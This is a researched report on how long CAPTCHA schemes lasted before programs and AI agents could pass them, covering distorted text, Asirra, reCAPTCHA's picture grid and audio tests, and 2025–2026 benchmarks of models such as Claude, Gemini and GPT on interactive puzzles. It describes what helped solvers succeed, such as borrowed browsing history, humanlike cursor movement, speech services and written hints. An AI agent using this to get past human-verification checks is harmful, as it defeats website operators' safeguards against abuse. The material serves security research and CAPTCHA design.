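In the table, the published break is the first public report of a pass rate of 1% or more. The lifetime is a range where only a year or a range of dates is available. A dash marks a date or lifetime that nobody appears to have recorded. Microsoft adjusted its test several times between 2002 and 2007, and Google redesigned reCAPTCHA's words repeatedly, so counting each redesign separately would give shorter lifetimes in those two rows.

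| Scheme | Release | Published break | Withdrawal | Lifetime to break | Lifetime to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZ-Gimpy at Yahoo | 2001 | 2002 | between 2003 and early 2008 | 1–2 years | 2–7 years |
| Microsoft (Hotmail) | 2002 | April 2008 | between 2008 and October 2011 | 5–6 years | 5–10 years |
| Yahoo, letters joined by lines | – | January 2008 | March 2008 | – | – |
| Yahoo, crowded letters | March 2008 | October 2008 | – | 7 months | over 7 months |
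| reCAPTCHA, distorted words | May 2007 | December 2009 | spring 2018 | 2.6 years | 10.8 years |
| Wikipedia | by 2011 | October 2011 | 2026 | – | over 14 years |

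## How long did image-recognition tests last?

As programs learned to read distorted text, designers turned to photographs, which people could understand at a glance and programs of the mid-2000s could not. In 2007, researchers at Microsoft released a test based on photos of cats and dogs, and a year later a program could pass it about one time in ten. Google's picture grid, launched in December 2014, lasted 15 months before researchers published a program that usually passed it. If a test stays valid until programs pass it as easily as people do, the grid lasted almost ten years.

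### Asirra's cats and dogs

Asirra showed visitors 12 photographs of cats and dogs and asked them to pick out all the cats. Elson, Douceur and colleagues (2007) reported in *Asirra* that people passed 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. They expected computers to have at most a 1 in 54,000 chance of passing unless machine vision made a major advance. A test version was online by 14 March 2007, when Heilmann (2007) pointed out on a web accessibility mailing list that blind people could not use it.

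Petfinder, a website that finds homes for stray animals, supplied the photos in exchange for an "adopt me" link under each one. The size of the collection mattered because an attacker can label a small one by hand and look up the answers afterwards. Douceur told The Spokesman-Review that this would take a weekend with 15 or so pictures. By then Petfinder had supplied 2.2 million and was adding 10,000 a day.

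The designers also relied on each test having 12 photos. If a program identifies each photo correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all 12 right with probability p¹². A program can therefore identify most photos correctly and still usually fail the test.

| Photos identified correctly | Chance of passing a set of 12 |
|---|---|
| 50% (blind guessing) | 0.024%, or 1 in 4,096 |
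| 60% | 0.22%, or 1 in 459 |
| 68% | 1% |
| 82.7% (a program in 2008) | 10.3% |
| 98.9% (a program in 2014) | 88% |
| 99.97% (people, worked back from their 99.6% pass rate) | 99.6% |

The designers' figure of 1 in 54,000 is lower than the rate for blind guessing, so they must have assumed some safeguard beyond the 12 photos. They estimated that a program using machine vision would pass 0.2% of the time, which corresponds to about 60% accuracy on single photos. Computer vision experts once thought it would be difficult to exceed 60%, according to a description of the Asirra photos on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data.

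On 24 March 2008, *Machine Learning Attacks Against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA* (Golle, 2008) reported a program that told cats from dogs correctly 82.7% of the time. It had learned to do this from colour and texture, so it did not need a general ability to recognise animals. Raising accuracy on single photos from 60% to 82.7% multiplied the pass rate on a full set by nearly 50. Even small revisions to the accuracy figure therefore matter. Another version of Golle's abstract, for a conference that October, gives 80.6% per photo, which works out to a 7.5% pass rate for the set.

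Golle's pass rate was ten times the 1% standard and a thousand times the 0.01% limit that Microsoft's own researchers had set for text tests. Asirra, like Yahoo's early test, had failed the stricter limit from its first day, because blind guesses pass more than 0.01% of the time.

Golle thought Asirra could still offer a good balance of security and convenience if it limited attempts, which reduced the damage from his attack. This was one of two ways the designers had proposed to widen the gap between people and programs. He recommended against the other, partial credit for near misses, because it would help programs much more than people. A program with his accuracy gets exactly 11 photos right about 26% of the time, while people rarely miss a photo. His view of Asirra was reasonable, given that less than three weeks later Microsoft's distorted-text test turned out to be much easier for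 programs.

Microsoft could also have shown more photos. With 25, Golle's program would have passed less than 1% of the time and people about 99% of the time, but the test would have taken about twice as long. This became impractical as programs improved. The technology news site BigDATAwire (October 2013) described a contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, to sort Asirra's photos, and said Golle's result had already made the test obsolete. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (2014) reported that Pierre Sermanet won with 98.9% accuracy. To limit a program that accurate to a 1% pass rate, the test would need 417 photos, which would take a visitor about 17 minutes at the original pace.

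People went on recommending Asirra long after its break was published in 2008. Bott (2012), in *finally a captcha that works for humans*, praised it because he kept having to refresh distorted-text tests until he got one he could read. In September 2014, a message in the mailing-list thread *web-security technologies, CAPTCHA, v1* still linked to it but called it an older project. Microsoft later closed the service, more than six years after the published break, though the exact date is unclear.

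### Google's picture grid in 2016

In the first version of Google's grid, visitors saw a sample picture and nine others, and had to select the ones with content similar to the sample. At a security conference in March 2016, Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis presented *I'm Not a Human*, which described a program that could solve the grid. Their full study, *I Am Robot*, reports that the program solved 70.78% of 2,235 live challenges, taking about 19 seconds on each, well within Google's 55-second limit.

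The program described the pictures using image-labelling services that companies sold for other purposes, so Sivakorn and colleagues only had to build the part that compared the descriptions and chose the answers. Google made this easier by reusing its material. Among 700 challenges the researchers had saved, six pairs were identical, and ten kinds of object, mostly food, accounted for more than 91% of the answers. Google's collection was small, a problem Douceur had described in 2007.

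Google also overlooked some mistakes. On the saved challenges, the best labelling service found exactly the right pictures about 40% of the time, but about 61% of its answers would have passed. Most challenges had two correct pictures among the nine, and three random choices include both one time in 12. If Google always forgave the extra choice, a random guess passed about 8% of the time, so the grid would have failed the 1% standard at launch. The 70.78% is impressive because it is about nine times the rate for guessing.

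Sivakorn and colleagues also sent the 700 saved challenges to a service that charged $2 per 1,000 and employed people to solve them. The workers solved 321 (46%) and ran out of time on 88. A version of the program that used no outside services solved 41.57% at practically no cost, so an attacker had little reason to keep paying people. This comparison doesn't show whether the program had caught up with people in general, because the workers were new to the test and in a hurry. Ordinary participants in the 2023 study by Searles and colleagues got 81% of a later version right.

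Facebook used a similar test, with 12 pictures to choose from, for users who sent suspicious links. The program solved 83.5% of 200 challenges. It did better than on Google's test partly because Facebook's pictures were larger, and partly because the wrong answers had nothing in common with the right ones, whereas all nine of Google's pictures might show food.

Google changed the grid and how it scored visitors after Sivakorn and colleagues reported their findings. The changes restored little of the test's security, since by 2020 another group's program solved 68% of challenges. In his 2018 talk *In Deep Trouble*, Polakis said it had become unrealistic to tell people from bots with simple tasks.

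### A program that always got through

*Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, September 2024) reported a program that solved 100% of the challenges, compared with 68–71% in earlier work. Google's pictures mostly showed traffic scenes by then, and the targets came from 13 kinds of object, such as buses, crosswalks and fire hydrants. Plesner and colleagues point out that dozens of companies were building self-driving cars, which have to recognise the same things. The test therefore depended on a weakness that a whole industry was already working to remove.

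The 100% success rate is a smaller advance than it looks. The recognition model, which Plesner and colleagues had trained further on about 14,000 labelled pictures, put a picture in the right category 82.4% of the time. That is almost the same as Golle's figure 16 years earlier, though choosing among 13 categories is harder than choosing between two. The program always got through because it could keep trying. Plesner and colleagues counted a run as a success if Google eventually accepted the visitor, however many challenges that took, while Sivakorn and colleagues had counted each challenge separately.

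The program needed fewer challenges per run when its browser looked more like a real user's to Google. It averaged 19.23 challenges with no browsing history or cursor movement, and 8.38 when the cursor moved more like a person's. Adding a real user's history and cookies cut the average to 2.71 and the longest run from 58 challenges to 8. The recognition model was the same throughout, so the roughly sevenfold difference came from Google's estimate of the visitor.

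*An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) also notes that visitors with no history on Google's services generally get harder challenges, and *Dazed & Confused* (2023) concludes that Google relies primarily on tracking cookies to judge visitors. A person who uses a fresh browser and blocks cookies may therefore have more trouble with the test than a program that uses someone else's browsing history.

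Limits on attempts still worked even though the program could solve the picture tests. When every run came from the same network address, the program passed 20 times and then got stuck on the 21st run, which the researchers abandoned after about 200 challenges. The 100% success rate applies to runs from changing addresses on Google's demonstration page. Each set-up had between 50 and 100 runs, and 100 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

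Plesner and colleagues also had a person solve the grid under the same conditions as their best program. The person needed 3.50 challenges on average and the program needed 2.71, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). This is good evidence that the grid no longer kept out a well-disguised program, but only weak evidence that the program and people perform equally well. The comparison used one person, and Google mostly gave that person a slower kind of puzzle in which new pictures replace the ones already clicked.

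The grid lasted 1.3 years if the 2016 result ended its usefulness and 9.8 years if the 2024 result did. The earlier date is more relevant to an operator worried about large-scale abuse, because a program that solves 40% of challenges at no cost is already cheaper than hiring workers. The later date shows only when the test stopped distinguishing people from programs at all.

### From trained solvers to general models

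A specialist program needs labelled examples of whatever it has to recognise. Plesner and colleagues' program could handle only nine of the 13 kinds of object in puzzles that cut one large picture into squares, and skipped the rest. By 2016, ready-made recognition services had begun to reduce this need for examples. In 2019, *Can Today's Machine Learning Pass Image-Based Turing Tests?* tested such services on 10,500 image CAPTCHAs and concluded that they could be used to pass these tests. Someone still had to write software to connect the service to the puzzle, a step that a general agent removes.

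In November 2025 the company Roundtable tested three such agents on Google's demonstration page, where every trial included picture challenges. Each agent was supposed to stop a trial after five challenges. *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* gives the results for whole trials and for each kind of challenge.

| Model | Trials passed | Fixed grid of nine | Clicked pictures replaced | One picture in 16 squares |
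|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 47.1% | 21.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 56.3% | 13.3% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 22.7% | 2.1% | 1.1% |

GPT-5 did worst largely because it reasoned for too long. It kept clicking and unclicking the same square until the challenge timed out. All three models struggled when new pictures appeared, because they often took the change for an error and tried to undo it. When the challenge was a single large picture, they had trouble seeing where an object ended and nearly always selected a neat rectangle of squares. Roundtable's researchers found this type of challenge the easiest of the three when they tried them themselves.

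The test had only 75 trials, apparently 25 for each model, so the gap between Claude and Gemini is a single trial. GPT-5's score is low enough to suggest a real difference, but part of that difference may come from the software that connected the models to the browser, which Roundtable says was partly to blame. Roundtable sells a rival way of checking that visitors are human, so it has some interest in showing that CAPTCHAs are weak. Even so, the lowest score is 28 times the 1% standard.

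In September 2026, the free general models that Sivakorn and Gottlieb tested passed 92.6% of live sessions, a much higher rate than in Roundtable's trials. Better models probably explain only part of the rise, because a session allowed up to 20 puzzles, compared with a nominal five in Roundtable's trials. Roundtable's test came almost 11 years after the grid's launch, and the 2026 test almost 12. General models may have reached Roundtable's level somewhat earlier, but the result for the agent built on GPT-4o is an average over many kinds of CAPTCHA, so it doesn't show when they did so on the grid.

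An operator can still slow a specialist program by changing the objects in the test, but slowing general models takes a different defence. Short time limits and pictures that change after a click hindered Roundtable's agents, but specialist programs had been handling both for years. An operator facing both kinds of attacker needs both defences, and each makes the test more tiresome for people.

### Dates and lifetimes

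The columns mean the same as in the table for distorted text, except that blind guesses do not count as breaks. The grid's row starts at its original launch, although Google has since changed the pictures, the types of puzzle and how it marks answers.

| Scheme | Release | Published break | Withdrawal | Lifetime to break | Lifetime to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asirra | March 2007 | March 2008 | after September 2014 | 1 year | over 7 years |
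| reCAPTCHA, picture grid | December 2014 | March 2016 | still in use in 2026 | 1.3 years | over 11 years |
| Facebook, picture choice | – | 2016 | – | – | – |

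## How long did audio tests last?

Audio tests are mainly a fallback for people who cannot see the picture. The visitor hears digits or words spoken over noise and types them. In 2008 researchers published programs that passed the audio tests of Google, Digg and reCAPTCHA between 45% and 71% of the time. reCAPTCHA, which had opened the year before, still offered an audio test in November 2026.

### The weaker of two tests

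On reCAPTCHA, a correct audio answer is enough to get in, so a program can skip the pictures. If a program passes the picture test 1% of the time and the audio test 50% of the time, it can get in 50% of the time by choosing audio, and harder pictures won't lower that rate. Digg's recording read out the characters in its picture, so a program that correctly transcribed the recording had solved both tests.

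Operators can't just drop audio. Abdullah, Karleka and colleagues (2023) point out in *Attacks as Defenses* that the W3C, which sets web standards, names audio CAPTCHAs as an important means of access. Making them harder hurts the people they are for. The paper also cites a study in which fewer than half of people's attempts succeeded. Blind visitors may hear the recording while other software is reading the page aloud, and they must remember the answer while they find the box to type it in. Google also offers a fallback with its newer hand-gesture check, so the problem will remain even after picture tests are gone.

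The first published break of Google's picture grid came in 2016, but a program had already solved reCAPTCHA's audio test 52% of the time in 2013. Unless Google strengthened the audio test in between, an attacker could have avoided the grid from its first day by choosing the audio test instead.

### Noise that troubled people more than programs

Designers of early audio tests relied on a 2002 study which found that people understood spoken digits in noise better than speech-recognition software did. That was true of general software, but not of a program trained on one particular test. For *Breaking Audio CAPTCHAs* (2008), Tam, Hyde and colleagues trained programs on 900 recordings from each of three websites and tested them on another 100. The best programs got 71% of Digg's recordings exactly right, 67% of Google's and 45% of reCAPTCHA's. reCAPTCHA accepted answers with one wrong digit,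 which raised the pass rate there to 58%. The group regarded 5% as enough to call a test broken.

Digg's test was the easiest because one woman had recorded every character and the background noise sounded like running water rather than a voice. Google played backward speech behind the digits but reused the same noise. reCAPTCHA had many speakers and more varied noise, and it required eight correct digits. By the time the study came out, reCAPTCHA had added more distortion and a larger set of numbers, and people passed its audio test only 70% of the time.

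In early March 2008, a security company claimed to have beaten Google's audio test. Tam and colleagues could not tell whether the company's program worked without human help or how often it passed, so their own study gives a safer date for the published break.

Three years later Bursztein, Beauxis and colleagues (2011), in *The Failure of Noise-Based Non-Continuous Audio Captchas*, tried one program on audio tests from six websites. Of the recordings it attempted, it solved 89% at Authorize, 82% at eBay, 49% at Microsoft, 45% at Yahoo and 41% at Digg. Including the recordings it skipped lowers Microsoft's rate to about 39%. Even for the hardest tests, the program needed only about 300 labelled recordings and 20 minutes of training.

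reCAPTCHA held out best, at 1.5%. That is about three right answers in 200, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 4%, and the test only just counts as broken by the 1% standard. Its designers had mixed in background voices that resembled digits, and the program could not tell them from the real ones. Steady or repetitive noise gave much less protection. On recordings that Bursztein and colleagues made themselves, their program stayed above 80% against nearly every kind of repetitive noise, even when the noise was louder than the voice.

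People also struggled with the same noise. The researchers paid online workers to transcribe 10,000 recordings from each of Microsoft, Yahoo and reCAPTCHA, and three workers agreed on only about one recording in ten. Almost a third of the answers they agreed on for Microsoft were wrong. Bursztein and colleagues could not test Google's audio because people found it too hard to transcribe reliably. The researchers suspected that the gap between people and machines is narrower for hearing than for sight, since the brain devotes much more of itself to seeing. That would be a reason for audio tests to expire sooner, but they did not test this explanation.

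### When ordinary speech recognition was enough

After 2011 Google kept redesigning reCAPTCHA's audio test, and specialists kept defeating it. Bock and colleagues recount that one group solved more than 99% of the recordings in 2012. The group's rate fell to 61% after Google changed the test, and was 60% after another change. The specialists' programs needed gigabytes of recordings to learn from, so attackers had to retrain them after each redesign. General speech services were still too inaccurate to replace these programs.

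That changed in March 2017, when Naked Security (2017), a security news site, reported that a researcher had defeated the audio test with Google's own speech-recognition service. The researcher gave no pass rate. Google moved to ten digits with noise over each one, and the method stopped working. In April, Bock, Patel and colleagues (2017) at the University of Maryland reported in *unCaptcha* that they had passed 85% of more than 450 live challenges using free public speech services, in less time than the recordings took to play. The ten-digit design had lasted a few months at most.

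Google then replaced the digits with spoken phrases. By 28 December 2018, the University of Maryland group was passing the new version about 90% of the time, as The Register reported in *Google-whisperers beat reCaptcha voice challenge with 90% success rate* (2019). The change may have helped programs, because companies build speech services to transcribe phrases, not isolated digits. In January 2021, Nikolai Tschacher said that Google's own speech service could pass the audio test again, according to ITPro's *Researcher breaks Google CAPTCHA using speech-to-text AI*.

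Speech recognition has also become cheaper since then. *Aura-CAPTCHA* (2025) cites evaluations in which the smallest version of Whisper, a free speech-recognition model from OpenAI, was 97% accurate on digit tests. Paid services reached 99% for under a cent per test. At a full cent each, 1,000 tests would cost $10, which is more than hired people charge, so the free model matters more to an attacker.

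*Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ding, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven audio CAPTCHAs in January 2026, with 30 recordings of each. It used speech-recognition services and audio-language models, which take in sound and can follow instructions about it. On every CAPTCHA, the best program passed at least 30% of the time. On Google's, programs passed 70% to 97% of the time, while people passed 23% of the time on their first attempt.

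Three people tried each recording, and Ding and colleagues kept only the result of whoever needed the most attempts, so the human figure of 23% is the share of recordings that all three got right on the first try. If their chances were independent, each person's first-try pass rate would be about 62%. Programs still did better than that, but by much less than the 23% figure suggests.

### Did audio expire sooner than text and pictures?

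*Aura-CAPTCHA* describes audio tests as "especially fragile". Checking this requires the same expiry point for each kind of test. Seven operators have a dated published break for both text and audio:

| Operator | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 2002 | by 2011 |
| Google | 2004 | 2008 |
| Microsoft | 2008 | 2011 |
| Authorize | 2011 | 2011 |
| reCAPTCHA | 2009 | 2008 |
| eBay | 2011 | 2009 |
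| Digg | 2011 | 2008 |

Researchers broke the text test first at three sites, the audio test first at three others, and both of Authorize's tests in the same year. The launch dates of most audio tests are unknown, so this order doesn't show how long they lasted. Researchers also paid less attention to audio, which may have delayed published breaks of audio tests.

reCAPTCHA allows a fairer comparison, since its audio test can't be older than the service, which opened in May 2007. The first published break of the audio therefore came within about 1.6 years, compared with 2.6 years for the distorted words and 1.3 years for the later picture grid. By this measure audio lasted less time than text but about as long as pictures.

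The difference between audio and visual tests is clearer if a test expires when programs match people. reCAPTCHA's audio reached that point in 2012, at most 5.6 years after launch, when a program got more than 99% right and left people almost no room to do better. The word test took 6.6 years and the picture grid 9.8. Audio has stayed in use longer than the word test, which Google switched off after 10.8 years. Bao, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *When Being Wrong Is Right* that Google and Amazon still offer audio. The claim that audio expires sooner is therefore right about parity with people, at least for this one operator, but wrong about how long websites keep using it.

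### New designs since 2022

Once speech services could transcribe noisy recordings, designers tried to exploit the particular mistakes those services still made. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) altered recordings slightly so that speech software would transcribe them wrongly. Abdullah and colleagues used a similar method in their test, Yeehaw Junction, and estimated that a program had a 1 in 25,000 chance of transcribing a test correctly. Their volunteers understood it better than Google's audio test.

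In November 2026, Bao and colleagues rebuilt nine earlier schemes, including Yeehaw Junction and aaeCAPTCHA, and tested seven audio-language models on them. The strongest attack on each scheme passed between 45% and 100% of the time. Only 24% of the 50 volunteers passed Yeehaw Junction, and 12% passed aaeCAPTCHA. Both schemes altered their audio to fool speech-recognition software, but the changes did not fool the newer models, and people struggled with them.

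Bao and colleagues propose a test in which the accepted answer is what people think they hear, even when it is physically wrong, so a program that measures the sound perfectly fails. One task uses sounds that seem to rise or fall forever. The best models passed it 19% of the time, and people passed it 78% of the time. Another task asks how many sounds a recording contains, and the accepted answer leaves out those that people can't hear. The best models passed this one 17% of the time, compared with 90% for people. It always has one of seven answers, so 17% is barely better than the 14% expected from blind guessing. When both tasks were required, the best models passed 3% of the time and people 76%.

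A model that learned to predict human mistakes could defeat this test, though better hearing alone would not. Bao and colleagues did not try models trained this way. A 3% pass rate without such training already counts as a break by the 1% standard. The volunteers took a median of 82 seconds over the two tasks. The study did not specifically recruit blind people.

Ding and colleagues' own design, IllusionAudio, reduces speech to a few whistling tones that people can follow once they have heard the clear version. None of the programs they tested passed it, and every volunteer succeeded on the first try. Without the clear version, 97% of the recordings took someone more than three attempts. They did not try programs trained on such speech, and Bao and colleagues left the design out because its code was not public. The design remains unbroken, but outsiders have had little chance to attack it.

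### ASCII art and overlapping voices

*Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, April 2026) proposed two tests based on skills that people evolved. In the first, visitors read letters and digits drawn with typed characters (ASCII art). In the second, they hear a spoken question with other voices talking over it and choose from five answers.

Chong tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL-30B on ASCII art, both as typed characters and as an image, and tested DeepSeek v3.2 on the typed version only. No model read a whole string correctly from the typed characters. On the image version, Gemini scored 0.16% and the other four scored zero. The sample size is unclear because Chong describes making 500 strings but gives the Gemini result as an average over 250, and 0.16% of either number is less than one string. The safest reading is that the models almost never passed.

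The audio test did much worse at keeping programs out:

| Model | Clear speech | Café noise | Random noise | Overlapping voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Audio Mini | 46% | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 75% | 50% | 59% | 48% |
| VoxTral Small | 73% | 31% | 46% | 40% |

Chong does not state the number of recordings. With five options, a program that ignores the recording is right 20% of the time, so one question cannot meet the 1% standard. Requiring three correct answers in a row would cut the pass rate for blind guessing to 0.8%, but Gemini would still pass about 11% of the time with overlapping voices. Even with clear speech, the models missed at least a quarter of the questions, which require general knowledge as well as hearing. Some of their errors are therefore not caused by the noise.

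Neither test has human scores. Chong acknowledges this and relies on the impression that ASCII art is easy to read. Overlapping speech may be difficult for people listening in a second language, so a low machine pass rate is hard to interpret until someone measures the human pass rate.

Chong expects the audio test to last longer than ASCII art, because engineers still find it difficult to pick out voices in noise after decades of work. So far, though, models do worse on ASCII art, and they already answer the audio questions at twice the rate of chance. Chong also expects ASCII art to fail once somebody trains a model on it, and sees no fundamental reason why it should be hard for models. Bao and colleagues did not include the audio test among their nine. Nobody appears to have published a re-test of either test by early December 2026, so eight months without a break is weak evidence that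 ASCII art still works.

### Dates and lifetimes

The columns mean the same as in the picture test table, and blind guesses again do not count as breaks. The first reCAPTCHA row covers every audio design since launch, and the next two rows list redesigns as separate tests. The last five rows are research proposals, so they have no withdrawal date.

| Scheme | Release | Published break | Withdrawal | Lifetime to break | Lifetime to withdrawal |
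|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Digg | – | 2008 | – | – | – |
| eBay | – | 2009 | – | – | – |
| Microsoft, Yahoo and Authorize | – | by 2011 | – | – | – |
| reCAPTCHA, all audio designs | 2007 or 2008 | 2008 | still in use in November 2026 | under 2 years | over 17 years |
| reCAPTCHA, ten digits | 2017 | April 2017 | by December 2018 | under 4 months | under 2 years |
| reCAPTCHA, phrases | 2017 or 2018 | December 2018 | after January 2021 | under 2 years | over 2 years |
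| Yeehaw Junction | 2023 | November 2026 | – | under 4 years | – |
| IllusionAudio | January 2026 | none | – | over 10 months | – |
| ASCII art | April 2026 | none | – | over 7 months | – |
| Overlapping voices | April 2026 | April 2026 | – | none | – |
| Bao and colleagues' two tasks together | November 2026 | November 2026 | – | none | – |

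## Have interactive puzzles held up against AI agents?

Many interactive puzzles have not held up, but some have. By February 2026, leading models passed certain puzzles 80% to 100% of the time. Puzzles that need exact clicks, careful counting or dragging still stopped most agents, and some agents understood a puzzle but failed because they ran out of time.

### Why operators wanted several steps

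Once programs could name the objects in a photograph, companies such as Arkose Labs began asking visitors to rotate an animal until it faces the right way, match icons, or drag a piece into a gap. Each extra step gives a program another chance to fail, as each extra photo did in Asirra. If people pass each step 98% of the time and a program passes 90% of the time, people will complete five steps about 90% of the time and the program about 59%.

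Teoh, Lin and colleagues point out in *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (2025) that operators can also switch to a new kind of puzzle very easily, whereas a specialist program usually handles only the kind it was trained on. When a puzzle involves dragging, the operator can check where the cursor started, how it moved and where it stopped, as well as the answer.

None of this made any puzzle type safe, and by 2023 specialist programs were passing Geetest's slider 96% of the time. It was still unclear how well programs would do on puzzles they had not been trained on.

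### Open CaptchaWorld and the re-test nine months later

Commercial puzzles are proprietary, so researchers mostly test agents on imitations. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, May 2025) contains 225 puzzles of 20 types modelled on those of Google and Arkose Labs. It leaves out warped text and plain picture sorting because simple programs could already solve them. People passed 93.3% of the time.

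Nine models then tried the puzzles through the same browser-control software, and each model met each type once. OpenAI's o3 did best at 40%, followed by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 25%, while GPT-4o scored 5.7%. o3's score amounts to eight of 20 puzzles, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. The study's results are also inconsistent. In its list of solved types, o3 has only seven, and another model, o1, has five although its reported pass rate is 5%. These problems are too small to explain the gap between people and agents, but they could change the ranking of the models.

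On a puzzle that asked for a dot at the end of a path, o3 identified the right spot but repeatedly clicked near the centre of the picture. On a sliding puzzle, it identified the goal but could not line up the piece. In a third case, it relied on the names of the image files and ignored what the pictures showed. Luo and colleagues also had people and models count the steps in each puzzle. People counted about three on average. For one puzzle that involved clicking icons in order, a person counted three steps and o3 counted five, because it included memorising the order and checking the page after each click as separate steps.

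In February 2026 much the same group reported in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* that this barrier had "effectively collapsed". Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 passed one puzzle type, Select Animal, every time. On Bingo, where the visitor swaps two cells to complete a line, models passed 80% to 90% of the time. Bingo has a limited number of possible swaps, so an agent that has read the grid correctly can check each one before it clicks.

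The group re-tested only some of the 20 types, and the two it discusses, Select Animal and Bingo, were not among the hard ones. In May 2025, all nine models passed Select Animal and two passed Bingo. No model passed any of nine other types, and re-testing those would show whether the puzzles no longer block AI agents.

*COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in December 2025 on 378 puzzles from 18 of the 20 types. GPT-5 scored highest, at about 60%. The models averaged above 40% on eleven types and below 20% on six. Of the nine types that every agent had failed in May, three were now above 40%, one was near 30%, and four were below 20%. The ninth, the sliding puzzle, was not tested. The models only had to state an answer, such as a number or a position in the picture, so an agent that also had to click and drag on a web page might have done worse.

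In August 2025, Teoh and colleagues reported that Halligan, a solver for unfamiliar puzzles, solved 60.7% of 2,600 challenges of 26 types, and 70.6% of new challenges from live websites over 30 days. Halligan used GPT-4o, which scored 5.7% in Open CaptchaWorld. The puzzles were different, but a gap that wide suggests that the software around a model matters a great deal. A model's low score in general-purpose software therefore doesn't show that a determined attacker using the same model would fail.

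### Puzzles built to defeat agents

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* introduced 27 new families of puzzles in response to the Bingo result. Some ask visitors to count holes in shapes, follow a die as it rolls along a path, or read text that is visible only while the picture moves. A program generates most of the puzzles, so an operator would not run out.

The group began with a larger pool of puzzle families and made about 20 pilot puzzles for each. It kept a family only if Gemini 3 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model, solved less than 30% of the pilot puzzles and people solved more than 90% of a sample of ten. This selection guarantees a low initial score for Gemini 3 Flash, but not for later models.

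On the final set, people passed 98.8% of the time and took 31 seconds on average. The best model, GPT-5.2, passed 5.9% of the time, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 3.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 3.0%. The other three models were at or near 1%. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 0.6% at its lowest reasoning setting to 3.2% at its highest. Claude Opus 4.5 passed between zero and six of 135 puzzles, depending on which of three programs controlled the browser.

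Many failures came from choosing the wrong kind of action. In one jigsaw, which a visitor solves by dragging pieces, the agent scrolled, assessed the picture and pressed submit without dragging anything.

The 98.8% figure comes from people with a background in computing. Eight people without one also tried all 27 families and passed 85.2% of the time, below the 90% the group had required in its pilot. At that rate, an operator who used these puzzles for the general public would turn away roughly one honest attempt in seven. The participant in their eighties passed two thirds of the puzzles. One family, which asks visitors to pick out views of the same three-dimensional frame, took even the people with a computing background two minutes per puzzle.

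### Is the cost argument right?

The group argues that attacks on its puzzles would be "financially ruinous" no matter how much the attacker spends. Its main evidence is that GPT-5.2 passed only 5.9% of the time in tests that cost $3,122.

The bills can't be compared directly because GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried only 135 puzzles, while the other four models tried all 519. The group used the smaller set because the most expensive models were so slow and costly to run. Dividing each model's bill by the number of puzzles it passed, which the pass rates for each family show, gives a fairer comparison.

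| Model | Puzzles tried | Passed | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 135 | 8 | $3,122 | $390 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 135 | 4 | $224 | $56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 519 | 6 | $50 | $8.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 519 | 5 | $28 | $5.66 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 519 | 6 | $27 | $4.43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 519 | 14 | $6.50 | $0.46 |

GPT-5.2 cost $390 per pass, more than 800 times as much as Gemini 3 Flash, which cost about 46 cents. The counts are small, so each figure could easily be off by a factor of two, but that hardly matters when the difference is this large. An attacker trying to make money would use the cheaper model.

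The group's conclusion still holds for bulk abuse, but now because hiring people costs less than running the model. Solving services charge at most half a cent per CAPTCHA, while Gemini 3 Flash cost about 90 times as much per solved puzzle. The services might charge more for puzzles that take half a minute, but not 90 times more. Gemini 3 Flash cost about 1.25 cents per attempt, so it would have cost more than a person even if it had passed every time. On these numbers, the puzzles add little protection against an attacker willing to hire workers, and agents won't be the cheaper option until the price of model attempts falls.

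Time limits are a better defence than cost. The high-reasoning models needed 16 to 77 minutes for a single complex puzzle, and GPT-5.2 sometimes took an hour over one step. A limit of two or three minutes would have stopped them whatever their budget.

When the group gave Gemini 3 Flash a short written hint for each family, its overall pass rate doubled to 6.4%. Nearly all of the gain came from one of the 27 families, Red Dot, in which visitors click dots as they appear. Its pass rate rose from 15% to 100%. If a website serves the families at random and lets visitors ask for another puzzle, its protection is closer to that of the weakest family than to the average, so the operator would have to drop Red Dot as soon as somebody published the result.

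The models in this study date from late 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger ones since, so the 5.9% measured in early 2026 is a poor guide to what agents could do on the same puzzles by December.

### When the manner of solving counts

Song and colleagues tested newer models in June 2026, though on different puzzles. Their benchmark, HLL (Humanity's Last Line of Verification), has ten families of puzzles, including warped text, sliders, jigsaws and tile puzzles. On plain pages, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model from the same company and generation, passed 35.4% of the time. Whether AI can pass a test can therefore depend on which current model is used.

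Song and colleagues then made the tests more like real websites. In one version, they surrounded the puzzle with irrelevant or misleading content. In another, which covered eight of the families, a correct answer counted only if the recorded clicks and drags fitted a plausible way of reaching it. The table gives pass rates for the five strongest models.

| Model | Plain page, ten families | Cluttered page, ten families | Answer only, eight families | Answer and manner, eight families |
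|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok-4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 51.0% | 11.3% |
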